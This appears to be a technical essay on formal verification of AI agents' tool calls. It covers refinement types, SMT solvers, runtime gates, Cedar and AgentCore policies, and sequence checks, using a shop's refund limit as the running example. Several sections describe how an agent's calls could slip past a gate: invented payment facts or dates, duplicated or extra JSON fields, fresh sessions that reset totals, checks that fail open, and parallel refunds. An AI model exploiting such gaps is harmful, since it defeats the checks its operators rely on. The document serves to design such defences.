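Rules can often be written without quantifiers. If an order has at most 20 items, "Every item on this order costs less than 500 dollars" becomes a list of conditions, one for each item. Rules about roles and permissions usually fit the fragment without functions, where a solver only has to consider a limited number of individuals. "Every employee has a supervisor" falls outside that fragment, because each supervisor is also an employee who needs a supervisor. Barrett and colleagues recall that Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can decide every statement of this general kind. Solvers still accept such statements and apply heuristics that often work.

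Jhala and Vazou keep quantifiers out of their predicates, while the verification languages Dafny and F\* allow them. One reason is the principle that whether a program has its declared type shouldn't depend on one solver's heuristics. Another is that when a check fails, the programmer can look for the cause in the code or the types without wondering whether the solver gave up. The same argument applies to a gate, whose owner may have to explain why it blocked an output.

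Whether a solver can always decide rules that multiply unknowns depends on whether the unknowns are whole numbers or real numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. A procedure does exist for real numbers. It divides the space of possible values into finitely many regions in which none of the formula's polynomials changes sign, then tests one point in each. The number of regions can grow very quickly as unknowns are added, so Z3 applies the method only to the parts of a formula that its search selects. Rules about moving machines often require multiplying real-valued unknowns.

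The simplest way to handle text is to keep it out of the solver. Ordinary code can extract the order number and the amount from a message and pass them to the solver as numbers, but that code then becomes one of the trusted parts.

A rule can be decidable and still be too slow to check. *LWeb* (2019), a project that proved security properties of a web framework in Liquid Haskell, names unpredictable checking time as that tool's main disadvantage. In one case, separating two conditions with a comma instead of "and" made the program's intermediate code grow exponentially, even though the program's meaning was the same.

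### Rewriting the percentage rule

Suppose the shop's policy sets a percentage, pct, between 0 and 100, and the model writes a program that pays

r = pct × (paid − refunded) / 100

rounded down to a whole dollar. Writing left for paid − refunded, as before, the shop wants a proof that 0 ≤ r ≤ left on every order. The product pct × left puts the formula into nonlinear whole-number arithmetic, where the solver may or may not find an answer.

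But pct can take only 101 values. For pct = 25, the program's definition of r becomes

100·r ≤ 25·left ≤ 100·r + 99

which is linear because 25 is a constant. If 80 dollars are left, only r = 20 satisfies it. The gate's author can write the same line for each k from 0 to 100 and join the cases with "or":

(pct = 0 ∧ 100·r ≤ 0·left ≤ 100·r + 99) ∨ … ∨ (pct = 100 ∧ 100·r ≤ 100·left ≤ 100·r + 99)

The solver then looks for an order for which r is negative or greater than left. It finds a contradiction in each of the 101 cases and returns "unsatisfiable". The rewriting is exact, so this result proves the original rule.

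With the stricter type 1 ≤ r ≤ left, the query becomes satisfiable. A percentage of 0 breaks the lower limit, and so does pct = 1 with 50 dollars left, because half a dollar rounds down to 0. The shop has to decide whether to give such a customer a dollar or refuse.

Splitting works on pct but would fail on left, which has no upper limit. The number of cases also grows quickly, from 10,201 for two independent percentages to more than a million for three. The author can avoid splitting by replacing the product with a new unknown p and telling the solver only that 0 ≤ p ≤ 100·left. One linear query then proves that r lies between 0 and left. However, the author must justify the bound on p by hand, and a counterexample may use a value of p that no percentage could produce.

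### When the solver doesn't know

The gate can always fail closed, but if the solver has a time limit, a correct program may fail the check on a busy server and pass on an idle one. SMT-LIB therefore has an option that limits the solver's work in steps instead of seconds, which makes the verdict repeatable for a given solver version.

Simplifying the rule may help the next attempt. The shop can replace a complicated condition with a stricter linear one. For example, if the original formula always allows at least 50 dollars, the new rule can be a flat limit of 50 dollars. Any program that meets the stricter rule also meets the original, but the check will wrongly reject some programs that meet only the original.

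Another option is to bound the domain. If the proof covers only orders of up to 10,000 dollars, every whole-number unknown in the refund formula has finitely many possible values, so the question becomes decidable even with multiplication. The limit is then a precondition, which the gate must check by evaluation before the program handles an order.

The remaining choice is to let the program run and test the unproved condition on actual values, as Flanagan (2006) does in *Hybrid Type Checking*. For each comparison of types, his checker tries to prove that the value always has the required type. If it succeeds, the program passes unchanged. If it disproves this, it rejects the program. If it times out, it accepts the program provisionally and inserts a *cast*, a test that runs each time a value passes that point and stops the program if the predicate is false. Flanagan argues that rejecting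 all uncertain programs would make the checker too hard to predict, while accepting them without a test would let violations through.

His example is a function that copies an n by m table of numbers into a list with a declared length of n × m. If the code creates a list of length n × m, the proof is trivial. If it creates one of length m × n, a weak solver might be unable to prove that the two lengths are equal, so the checker inserts a run-time test that never fails. If the code mistakenly uses m × m, the solver may find a counterexample by trying a few values. Otherwise, the run-time test catches the error the first time someone supplies a table that isn't square.

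For the percentage program, the cast is the line "stop unless 0 ≤ r ≤ paid − refunded", placed just before the payment. This test keeps the refund within its limits whether or not the solver could decide the formula. A failed test can still leave a batch half-finished, unless the program computes and tests all the night's refunds before it pays any.

A cast can only check a predicate that a computer can evaluate on one value. It can check that a number is prime, as Flanagan points out, but not that the program eventually finishes. No single test can examine all of a function's results, so the cast wraps the function and checks the argument and the result at every call.

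Knowles (2014) proves in *Executable Refinement Types* that, compared with any checker restricted to a decidable fragment, the hybrid checker either catches some errors before the program runs that the restricted one misses, or accepts some correct program that the restricted one rejects. Sage, a language he helped build, also records failed casts in a database and consults it in later checks, so each failure can occur at run time only once.

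### Recursive functions through reflection

Some rules need a function that calls itself. A typical example is total, which sums a list of refunds. The total of the empty list is 0, and the total of any other list is its first refund plus the total of the rest. A solver given this definition as a statement about all lists could unfold it forever, but without any definition it would treat total as uninterpreted and could prove almost nothing about it.

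Vazou and Jhala (2016), in *Refinement Reflection*, found a middle way. They copy the function's code into its own result type, so that every call to total gives the solver one unfolding of the definition, for that particular list and no other. To prove that the refunds 30 and 50 add up to 80, the programmer mentions three calls:

- total([30, 50]) = 30 + total([50])
- total([50]) = 50 + total([])
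- total([]) = 0

The solver receives three equations and needs only linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions to combine them. The query stays decidable because the programmer, not the solver, controls how many times the definition unfolds.

Proving a claim about all lists, such as "if no refund is negative, the total isn't negative", requires induction. The programmer writes the proof as a recursive function that handles the empty list directly and, for a longer list, calls itself on the rest of the list to prove the claim for that part. The checker has to confirm that this function terminates, for the same reason as with diverge in the Haskell example.

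So reflection keeps the solver's task decidable by leaving the difficult part to whoever writes the proof. In a later paper also titled *Refinement Reflection*, Scott, Newton and colleagues (2017) automated much of the unfolding with a search procedure, but the proof writer still has to supply the induction and any supporting facts. The *LWeb* team often had to invoke the same algebraic laws by hand, because Liquid Haskell lacks the *tactics*, or reusable proof steps, of proof assistants such as Coq. This extra work may matter less when an AI model writes the proof. Domínguez and Spiwack report that code completion wrote most of one of their lemmas, and the checker verifies a lemma the same way no matter who wrote it.

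### How hard people find it

Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025), in *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, studied 19 developers working with Liquid Haskell. Twelve knew Haskell but were new to refinement types. In sessions of up to two hours, they followed a short tutorial and then worked through an exercise on queues while thinking aloud. The other seven had used the tool before, mostly in academic research. They gave interviews and walked the researchers through a project. The study identified nine barriers, ranging from installation to error messages.

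The most relevant finding for policy writers is that people struggled to decide what to require. In pilot sessions, finding a suitable condition for one exercise took more than 30 minutes, and the researchers dropped it. Several newcomers wrote conditions that were too weak. For a function that removes one element from a queue, one participant required only that the new queue be shorter, not that it be shorter by exactly one. The checker can't flag this, because both correct code and code that throws away half the queue pass the weak condition. An experienced user once added a definition that made every check succeed, and later discovered that it contradicted the other assumptions. The extra query that Bierman and colleagues run on the context would have exposed the contradiction.

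All seven experienced users had trouble telling why automation had failed and when to start writing a proof by hand. Six described problems with speed or with the solver itself. One recalled a full check that took about five hours, and another had seen Z3 loop forever. Error messages also frustrated them. One user paraphrased a typical message as "5 is not less than 4", which is true but doesn't show what to fix.

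The researchers warn against using their counts to estimate how common each problem is. The sample was small, one person did most of the analysis, and the tutorial used an older version of the tool. Queues and research prototypes are also harder to specify than a refund limit. Weak conditions are probably still a problem for gates, because they come from the choice of rule, which even a perfect solver would not fix.

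Domínguez and Spiwack are more optimistic, though their evidence is a case study of their own programming. They used Liquid Haskell to track variable names in compiler code, where one name can accidentally take on the meaning of another. In their first example, they added types to an existing function without changing its code. The checker still missed a deliberate bug because it broke a rule about the order of steps, which requires the code to test each name before adding it to the set of names in use. They fixed this by hiding the set behind an operation that always does both.

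They also recommend passing assumptions to a function as explicit arguments, even if the function never uses them, because the solver then has less to reconstruct. In a refund program, this could mean passing the order's full payment history to a function that needs only the remaining amount.

Their larger example took three minutes in total but only 11 seconds of solver time, so most of the delay came from Liquid Haskell. They ran into 18 bugs and usability problems in the tooling, one of which forced them to assume the type of an important function instead of checking it. They conclude that the tools are not ready for widespread use but expect them to be fairly soon.

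## Checking a single structured output or tool call

A gate that checks one finished tool call only has to evaluate the rule, so it needs very little of the machinery of refinement types and SMT solvers. The difficulties are that the gate may apply the rule to the wrong facts, or the shop may pay out money by a route the gate doesn't cover.

Even short checks can help a lot. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an AI agent on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The booking tools check that a call is well formed but not that the airline's policy allows it. In 78% of the failed runs, the database ended wrong although no tool had reported an error. Adding four small checks that run before the tools raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Almost all the gain came from one check on whether a booking was eligible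 for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time.

### The procedure for one refund

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of 90 dollars on order 7, the order from the earlier examples. The gate takes four steps:

1. It parses the output into a typed record, here an order number and a whole-number amount. If the text doesn't fit, the gate rejects it.
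2. It fetches the facts that the rule needs. The shop's records show that order 7 has paid = 120 and refunded = 40, and which customer placed it.
3. It evaluates the predicate. 1 ≤ 90 ≤ 80 is false.
4. It acts on the result. If the predicate is true, the call goes to the refund tool. If it is false, the gate rejects the call and returns the reason, and the model may try again. After repeated failures, or in a case the rules don't cover, the gate hands the request to a person.

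The order number also comes from the model. If the model gives another customer's order number, the gate will look up accurate facts about the wrong order. The predicate therefore also has to require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and the gate has to get that customer's identity from the login system.

The reason for a rejection should be specific enough to act on. The *NOMOS* gate returns the name of the rule and the policy sentence behind it. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver at this step and returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a small set of conditions that cannot all hold together. Its agent gets up to three new attempts before control goes back to the user. Each attempt is a new call and has to go through all four steps. Retries also affect the gate's error rate, which a later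 section calculates. In *NOMOS*, a user's confirmation covers only one attempt, because an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the user approved.

If the reason given for rejecting a call includes the limit, such as "at most 80 dollars", the model may retry with 80 dollars even if the customer was owed 30, and the gate will let that call through.

Some gates also check the result a tool returns. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition. A postcondition might require a payment tool to return a confirmation number. If the result breaks the postcondition, the monitor stops the run, because the earlier checks relied on a description of the tool that was wrong. This check happens after the call, so the payment may already have gone out.

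### What a schema can express

Developers usually do the first step with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of a record's fields and what each may contain. Models typically write tool calls in JSON, a text format whose usual schema language is JSON Schema. Metere (2026) notes in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* that both OpenAI's function calling and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, use JSON Schema to check field names, types and lists of allowed values.

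JSON Schema can also set a minimum and a maximum, require text to match a pattern, or accept either of two record shapes, so it can express some refinement types, such as {amount : int | 1 ≤ amount ≤ 500}. But the limits have to be constants. The standard has no general way to require that one field is at most another, or that one is the sum of two others. Refinement types can easily express these relations. *Refinement Types for Ruby*, by Kazerounian, Vazou and colleagues, for example, describes a system in which the type of each argument to a function may mention the other arguments.

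The refund rule requires still more, because paid and refunded are not in the call at all. Suppose the shop makes the agent split each refund into goods and shipping, which must add up to the amount. The table shows what each kind of check catches on order 7:

| Proposed refund | Schema | Relation between fields | Limit from the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount "eighty" | Fails | Not reached | Not reached |
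| Goods 50, shipping 10, amount 80 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Goods 80, shipping 10, amount 90 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Goods 70, shipping 10, amount 80 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A developer could generate a fresh schema for each order, with a maximum of 80 for this one. That works, but the program that writes the schema then does the lookup and the subtraction, so it becomes one of the trusted parts.

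Amazon's AgentCore, a commercial service, has the same limitation. It puts a gateway between agents and their tools and checks each call against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service derives a typed description of each call from the tool's own schema, and rules can use the call's inputs and the caller's identity. The rules can't look up an order. An extension called Dogwood, which AWS describes separately, adds the history of the current session, but that would not include a refund from last month. A shop that wants the 80-dollar limit has to enforce it in the refund tool or in its own check.

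Even with a constant limit, the refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* doesn't quite match its stated requirement. The requirement allows refunds of 500 dollars or less, but the rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

### Facts the model must not supply

Suppose the shop adds `paid` and `refunded` to the fields of the call to save a database lookup. The agent sends `amount = 90`, `paid = 200` and `refunded = 40`. The gate computes 1 ≤ 90 ≤ 160 and lets the refund through. Every field has the right type and the predicate is true, so a solver would also accept the call, even if the customer never paid 200. The model could send the wrong price without being malicious, for example by copying the 200 from a message in which the customer misremembered it.

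This mistake is easy to make even for people who know about it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes a customer's tier, which comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter, from the tool's inputs, which come from the model. Yet a later example blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date and reads that date from the tool's inputs, so an agent can get around the rule by supplying a recent date.

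When a tool call lacks an input that a check needs, the omission is at least visible. *interwhen* (2026) describes a check on where a refund goes when a customer cancels an order. The check needs the order number, the refund's destination and the original source of payment, but the cancellation call contains only the first two, so the payment source has to come from somewhere else. *interwhen* generates each check with a proof that its code matches its specification, but that proof doesn't show whether the payment source is correct.

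Winston and colleagues fill such gaps with a language model, which reads the conversation and extracts a value for each variable in the rules. The model becomes a trusted component, so the solver's result is only as reliable as the extraction. *NOMOS* instead accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. If the agent writes "the user has approved this transfer", that doesn't count as approval. The right source depends on the fact. A customer's message can establish whether they agreed to something, but not how much they paid.

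### When a fact is missing

When the trusted source returns no value, the outcome depends on what the gate has the solver check. Winston and colleagues use the solver to check whether the rules, the known facts and the proposed call can all hold together, and they allow the call if the result is "satisfiable". As with the chat assistant's "yes" about the 50 dollars, this shows only that the call could be legal. If the refund records are down, a refund of 90 dollars passes because `refunded` could be 0.

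The same query also permits actions that a loosely written rule fails to forbid. In one version of the airline policy, the formulas allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid it afterward, so the solver allowed late cancellations. A safer gate checks for entailment, which means an action passes only if the information on file proves it legal. Both the 90-dollar refund and the late cancellation then fail for lack of proof.

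The same choice arises for gates that don't use a solver. *NOMOS* distinguishes between prohibitions, which block a call while a condition is true, and preconditions, which block it until a condition is true. "Block if nothing is left to refund on the order" and "block unless something is left" are equivalent when the refund records are available. When the records are missing, the first rule lets the call through and the second stops it. The *NOMOS* compiler therefore prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

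Both groups tested their gates on the τ²-bench airline tasks. With the solver, invalid calls fell from about half of all state-changing calls to 29%, and the agent also made somewhat fewer correct calls. With *NOMOS*, violations fell from 66.3% of state-changing calls to 2.6%, while compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113. The studies used different agents and counted violations differently, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of giving the solver the wrong query.

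### Making the verdict binding

A check can reliably prevent an effect only if every route to that effect passes through it, a requirement security engineers call *complete mediation*. AgentCore's rules run outside the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), so the agent can't edit them, but they cover only traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent that also has the database password, or can run commands on the server, can issue a refund without going through the gateway. Less obviously, a limit on the refund tool alone doesn't limit what the shop gives away if the agent can also grant store credit or lower the price of a past order.

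The tool must also execute the same object that the gate checked. Suppose the model writes a JSON record with the amount field twice, first as 80 and then as 800. The JSON standard doesn't specify which value to use, so the gate could keep the first and check 80 while the tool keeps the last and refunds 800. Extra fields can cause a similar problem. A record type in the language of Bierman and colleagues accepts any record that has at least the listed fields, and JSON Schema also allows extra fields by default. If the refund tool has an optional currency field that the gate's author forgot, an unchecked value there can turn a refund of 80 dollars into one of 80 pounds. The gate can avoid both problems by building a new call from the fields it has checked and discarding the original text.

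When a check breaks, the gate must fail closed, meaning it blocks the output or call. Bierman and colleagues point out that a type test can get stuck if its predicate does, for example because the predicate reads a missing field. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the software instead logs the error and lets the call through if a check crashes, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate work. That is reasonable on a benchmark, but in a payment system, anyone who finds an input that crashes the check can bypass it. AgentCore blocks every call unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it.

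Finally, the facts used in the check have to stay true until the tool acts. Suppose the agent sends two refunds of 80 dollars on order 7 at almost the same moment. Both checks read refunded = 40, both pass, and the shop refunds a total of 200 dollars on a 120-dollar order. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, and agents are prone to it because they often pause to generate text between steps. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 benchmark tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read that could have changed since. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the problem to be common across ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

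Lilienthal and Hong tried merging the tool that reads with the tool that acts. This cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, mostly by removing the model's thinking time. A shorter gap makes a collision less likely, but other programs can still change the data within 0.07 seconds. To close the gap, the shop can let the database check and update the order in a single operation:

```
UPDATE orders
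SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 7 AND refunded + 80 <= paid
```

The database applies the change only if the condition still holds, and it reports how many rows it changed. The first request raises `refunded` to 120. The second changes no rows, so the gate rejects it. The shop sends the money only after a successful update and reverses the entry if the payment fails.

The shop can also attach the condition refunded ≤ paid to the table, so that the database rejects any entry that breaks it. Microsoft's language M, which Bierman and colleagues studied, expresses such table constraints as refinement types. The constraint also catches refunds that bypass the gate, if they are recorded in the table. The facts can change while a refund awaits human approval, just as they can while a slow model runs. If a manager approves the refund an hour later, the gate should fetch the facts and evaluate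 the rule again before paying.

### A dispatch function with a refined argument

Metere tries to build complete mediation into the types of the program that runs the agent. The paper concerns *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Each skill comes with a list of declared capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the internet. All tool calls go through one function, which has this type:

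dispatch : {c : Call | capability(c) ∈ declared} → Result

The paper proves that if dispatch type-checks, no call with an undeclared capability can reach a tool, whatever the model does. A skill that declares only web search could then never make a payment, even if a malicious web page gave an attacker full control of the model. The proof assumes that no other code path leads to the tools, which someone has to establish separately. A further layer analyzes the skill's scripts, since a permitted script might do more than it declares, and another searches for sessions in which something changes without a matching log entry.

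Metere lists three risks that remain. The model can leak sensitive information in an ordinary message, which uses no capability. The world can change between approval and execution. And someone can trick or pressure a human operator into approving a bad call.

The theorem is plausible but covers less than it seems to. A type checker runs before the program does, when the model hasn't yet produced any calls, so it can only reject code that passes a call to dispatch without first testing the capability, not a particular call. The run-time test establishes the predicate, just as the "if" in the refund program established that requested ≤ left. Metere advises keeping either the type or the run-time test but not both, because a maintainer might delete a test that looks redundant. This is poor advice for output from a model, since without the test the checker would have to assume that the model's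 call satisfies the predicate.

The type is also coarse. If a skill declares payments, a refund of 500 dollars has the right type, just as one of 80 does. The shop would have to add its refund rule to the predicate. The paper's limit on leaks fails for the same reason. Metere calculates that a call can reveal at most log₂(n + 1) bits when a skill declares n capabilities, or about 3.5 bits for ten. But this counts only *which* capability the call uses. A permitted web request also includes an address, which has room for hundreds of characters of stolen text.

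The proofs are short sketches, and one definition doesn't match its theorem. Metere defines containment to mean that no undeclared capability appears in a session, even in a call that the gate denied, but the type restricts only executed calls. If a model attempts a forbidden payment and the gate denies it, the session violates the definition even though the gate worked correctly. Changing the definition to count only executed calls would fix this.

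The released code differs more from the text. It is ordinary JavaScript in which dispatch raises an exception when a capability isn't on the list, so the check happens at run time rather than through type checking. The search through sessions doesn't use an SMT solver either. By default it tries every possible sequence of calls. With ten capabilities and eight calls there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences, which a computer can work through. But the paper assumes sessions of around 100 calls between log checks, which would mean 11¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, sequences. Even the worked example, with three capabilities, would need 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The paper reports that the solver Z3 handled this example in a few seconds. That is possible because a solver doesn't have to list the sequences one by one, but the default release can't reproduce the result. If the gate's decision depends only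 on the current call, a proof about one arbitrary call would cover sessions of any length without a search.

A builder can still use the basic design, in which every tool call goes through one entry point that checks it, and a type makes the compiler report an error if a programmer forgets the check.

### Contracts with automatic repair

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that wraps each call to a language model in a similar check. "DbC" stands for *design by contract*, a method in which programmers specify what each software component requires and guarantees. Here the contract consists of types for the input and output, preconditions on the input, and postconditions on the output. The programmer writes each condition as a short function that either returns true or raises an error with an explanation.

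The layer first checks the input's type and preconditions, then prompts the model for an output, and then checks the output's type and postconditions. If a condition fails, the layer prompts the model again with the explanation and an instruction to correct the data. It keeps the earlier errors in the prompt so the model doesn't repeat them, and it stops after a set number of attempts.

Repairing an output is harmless if the layer checks the new version in full, but repairing an *input* is riskier because the model may fill in a missing field with a value that satisfies the conditions. If that field is the price the customer paid, the model is once again setting its own refund limit. The layer can also fail open, because when all repairs have failed, the program can return the model's raw output unchanged instead of a safe default. Leoveanu-Condrei presents this as a strength, because a failed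 contract never stops the system. That may suit a tool that drafts summaries, but a refund gate has to stop when a contract fails.

Each contract also gets a success probability, the share of test runs in which every condition passed. To simplify the calculation, the paper sorts the conditions into groups and multiplies the groups' success rates as if the groups were independent. If three groups each pass in 90% of runs, multiplying gives about 73%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if the groups never fail together, to 90%, if they always do. Counting the runs in which every condition passed avoids the need to assume independence.

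This probability describes how often the model meets the contract, which is useful for comparing models and estimating costs. The check on any one output is still deterministic. The paper reports no experiments, and its formal proofs are still planned.

Leoveanu-Condrei also proposes that two agents that satisfy the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts. They can still differ in ways the contracts don't check. For example, an agent that refunds exactly 1 dollar to everyone with money left on their order satisfies the refund type on every call, and so does an agent that refunds each customer the right amount.

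## Checking sequences of actions, and the rules themselves

Suppose the shop's gateway can't look up orders, so the shop writes the limit for order 7 into the rule as a constant of 80 dollars per refund. The agent then sends three refunds of 30 dollars each for that order. Each call satisfies 1 ≤ 30 ≤ 80, but the shop has paid out 90 dollars on an order that had only 80 dollars left to refund.

The original rule, r ≤ paid − refunded, stops the third refund because by then the records show refunded = 100 and only 20 dollars remain. Although the rule is checked on one call at a time, it accounts for earlier calls because `refunded` is the total of all earlier refunds on the order. For many rules about sequences, the database has no such column, so the gate has to summarize the earlier calls itself.

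### Carrying history into the rule

For the refund limit, the gate can keep a running total that starts at 0 and grows by r whenever a refund of r goes through. The rule becomes total + r ≤ 80. For the three refunds, the gate evaluates 30 ≤ 80, 60 ≤ 80 and 90 ≤ 80, and blocks the third refund. The gate is still only evaluating the rule on known values, so it needs no solver.

The information the gate must store depends on the rule. A limit on the total requires one number. "Look up an order before refunding it" requires the set of orders the agent has looked up. "At most 80 dollars in any 24 hours" requires the amount and time of each recent refund, because old ones drop out of the window. The monitor that He and colleagues built for *SOTERIA* keeps the most general record, a list of every call with its arguments and result. It appends the proposed call to this list and evaluates the rules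 on the extended list.

A history doesn't help much with a rule that demands a *later* action, such as "after every refund, email the customer". The agent breaks that rule by stopping too early, not by making any single call, and by then the refund has gone out. A run-time check can also stop the agent partway through a task. If the agent has promised a customer three payments of 30 dollars, the gate will let two through and block the last, when it would have been better not to start. Catching either problem in time requires looking ahead.

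### Searching every short sequence in advance

*Bounded model checking* uses a solver to look for a sequence of at most k steps that breaks a rule. The person who sets it up has to describe the starting state, what the gate allows at each step, and what each call changes. For three refunds under the constant limit, with t0 to t3 as the running totals, the query is:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
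(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const r1 Int)
(declare-const r2 Int)
(declare-const r3 Int)
(declare-const t0 Int)
(declare-const t1 Int)
(declare-const t2 Int)
(declare-const t3 Int)
(assert (= t0 0))
(assert (<= 0 r1 80))
(assert (= t1 (+ t0 r1)))
(assert (<= 0 r2 80))
(assert (= t2 (+ t1 r2)))
(assert (<= 0 r3 80))
(assert (= t3 (+ t2 r3)))
(assert (> t3 80))
(check-sat)
```

Each pair of assertions in the middle describes the gate's limit on one call and then the call's effect on the total. An amount of 0 stands for a step without a refund, so the query also covers sequences of one or two refunds. The last assertion describes the violation.

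The solver returns "sat", perhaps with r1 = r2 = r3 = 30 and t3 = 90. It could also return r1 = 80, r2 = 1 and r3 = 0, since two refunds are enough to exceed the limit. To find the shortest violation, one can start with a single call and add one call at a time until the answer changes from "unsat" to "sat".

If the gate is given the running total, the limit on the first call becomes `(<= 0 r1 (- 80 t0))`, and the other two limits change in the same way. The solver then returns "unsat", which means that no sequence of up to three refunds can take the total above 80, because the last refund can add at most 80 − t2 to a total of t2.

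That result doesn't cover a fourth refund, but for this rule a one-step proof covers sessions of any length. The solver looks for a call that the gate allows and that takes the total from 80 or less to more than 80. No such call exists, and the starting total of 0 is within the limit, so the total can never exceed 80.

One-step proofs can fail even when a gate is correct, though. Suppose the shop instead allows two refunds per order, each of at most 30 dollars. The total refunded can never exceed 60, but the one-step query returns a counterexample with a total of 80, no refunds so far, and a new refund of 30. This counterexample is spurious because an order without refunds has a total of 0. To rule it out, whoever writes the rule has to add the condition that the total is at most 30 times the number of refunds, and prove that each call preserves this too. A bounded search never produces such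 a case because it begins from the real starting state, which is one reason to use it even though it covers only k steps.

Either way, the result depends on the description of the tools. If the agent can also grant store credit and the formulas leave that tool out, the solver will still return "unsat" even though the agent can give away more than 80 dollars. The search doesn't need a description of the model, because it covers every sequence of the listed calls, including ones an agent is unlikely to try.

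### Finding mistakes in the policy

The solver can also examine the rules before an agent has produced anything. The unknowns are then the fields of an imaginary request. Four searches are useful for almost any policy:

| Mistake | What the solver looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A request to which two incompatible rules both apply | "Refund card payments to the card" and "Pay refunds over 50 dollars as store credit" clash on a 60-dollar card refund |
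| Rule that never fires | A request that the rule permits and no other rule forbids | Managers may refund 600 to 1,000 dollars, but another rule forbids every refund over 500 |
| Gap | A request that no rule covers | A rule covers refunds under 50 dollars and another covers those over 50 |
| Unintended change | A request that the old and new versions treat differently | "Less than 500" replaces "500 or less", which changes the verdict on exactly 500 |

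The check for a rule that never fires finds a problem when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no request exists on which the rule makes a difference. The other three checks find a problem when the solver returns "satisfiable", and it then supplies a request that shows the problem.

Google's verifier for CEL (Common Expression Language, a small language for writing conditions), from August 2026, includes an example rule that allows network ports above 1024 or at most 80. To test whether the rule covers every port, the query negates it, which leaves 80 < port ≤ 1024, and the solver returns a port in that range. This gap could matter a good deal because it includes port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, but the solver can't determine whether the rule's author intended it. A gate that blocks whatever no rule permits would wrongly reject that traffic, while a gate that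 allows by default would let through ports that nobody had considered.

A policy can pass all four searches and still differ from the manual it came from. Testing for that requires a second formal version of the manual to compare it with. To produce tests for agents that must follow long written procedures, *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write both versions. From a section of the manual, the language model writes a scenario and a list of checks on the agent's calls. It separately writes a *world model*, which describes what each tool requires and changes. In one scenario, an employee wants a monitor that the warehouse has in stock, so the agent must not order a new one.

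A solver then looks for sequences, up to a fixed length, on which the two versions disagree. If a sequence passes every check but violates the world model, the checks may be too weak. For example, if the check against ordering a new monitor were missing, the solver could return a sequence that includes a purchase order. If a sequence fits the world model but fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict. In both cases the world model could also be wrong, and Anand and colleagues don't assume it is correct. The disagreement goes back to the language model for repair, and a person steps in only if that fails.

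They used this method to build 285 tasks in six domains, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. The method should be good at catching slips, since two separate attempts are unlikely to omit the same step by accident. It is weaker when a sentence is ambiguous, because the language model may misread it the same way twice, and the solver can't detect an error that both versions share.

### What AWS has deployed

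Since December 2025, the gateway in AgentCore, a product of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has checked tool calls against rules written in the Cedar language. In August 2026, AWS added Dogwood, which lets those checks take earlier actions into account. In December 2026, it released a preview of Greenlight, which helps people write and analyze the rules.

Cedar considers one request at a time, so the same request always gets the same answer, whatever came before it (InfoQ, 2026). Automated analysis relies on this. With the policy fixed, the only unknowns are the fields of one request, so a solver can search all possible requests for conflicts or gaps. AWS gives this as a reason for choosing Cedar, because the approach scales only if people can reason about the policies more easily than about the agent. When a real call arrives, the gateway only evaluates the rules.

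The drawback is that Cedar can't stop the three refunds. Amazon's example when it launched the service was a rule against refunds above 1,000 dollars, and three refunds of 400 dollars would each pass it. People can also write rules in English, which the service translates into Cedar and validates, according to AWS. A validated rule may still differ from what its author intended.

A Dogwood rule can require that some event happened earlier, that a condition has held since some event, or that a count or sum over past events stays within a limit. In the main example of AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if, within the past hour, someone approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. The gateway records each event and evaluates the conditions on every request. AWS doesn't describe any proof about sequences of requests under these rules. A search over single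 requests wouldn't be enough for such a proof, because the verdict also depends on the history. The solver would need something like the three-call query above.

A sum over recent refunds would block the third payment of 30 dollars, but several details can undermine the limit:

- History belongs to a *session*, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. Three refunds in three sessions would therefore all pass, so the shop's own software should choose the ID, and the agent should have no way to change it.
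- No condition can look back more than 24 hours.
- Adding or changing a temporal rule ends all open sessions, and the next ones start with an empty history. An administrator who edits an unrelated rule at noon thus resets every running total.
- If a condition refers to the same action as the current request, it includes that request. An author who doesn't know this might write "sum so far plus this refund" and count the refund twice, which would block the second payment of 30 dollars.

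The shop should keep the money total in its database, where a new session can't reset it. Dogwood suits rules about the order of actions within one conversation, such as requiring an approval before a sale. The agent has to wait for the approval's result before it requests the sale, because a rule that depends on that result can't match until the gateway has recorded it.

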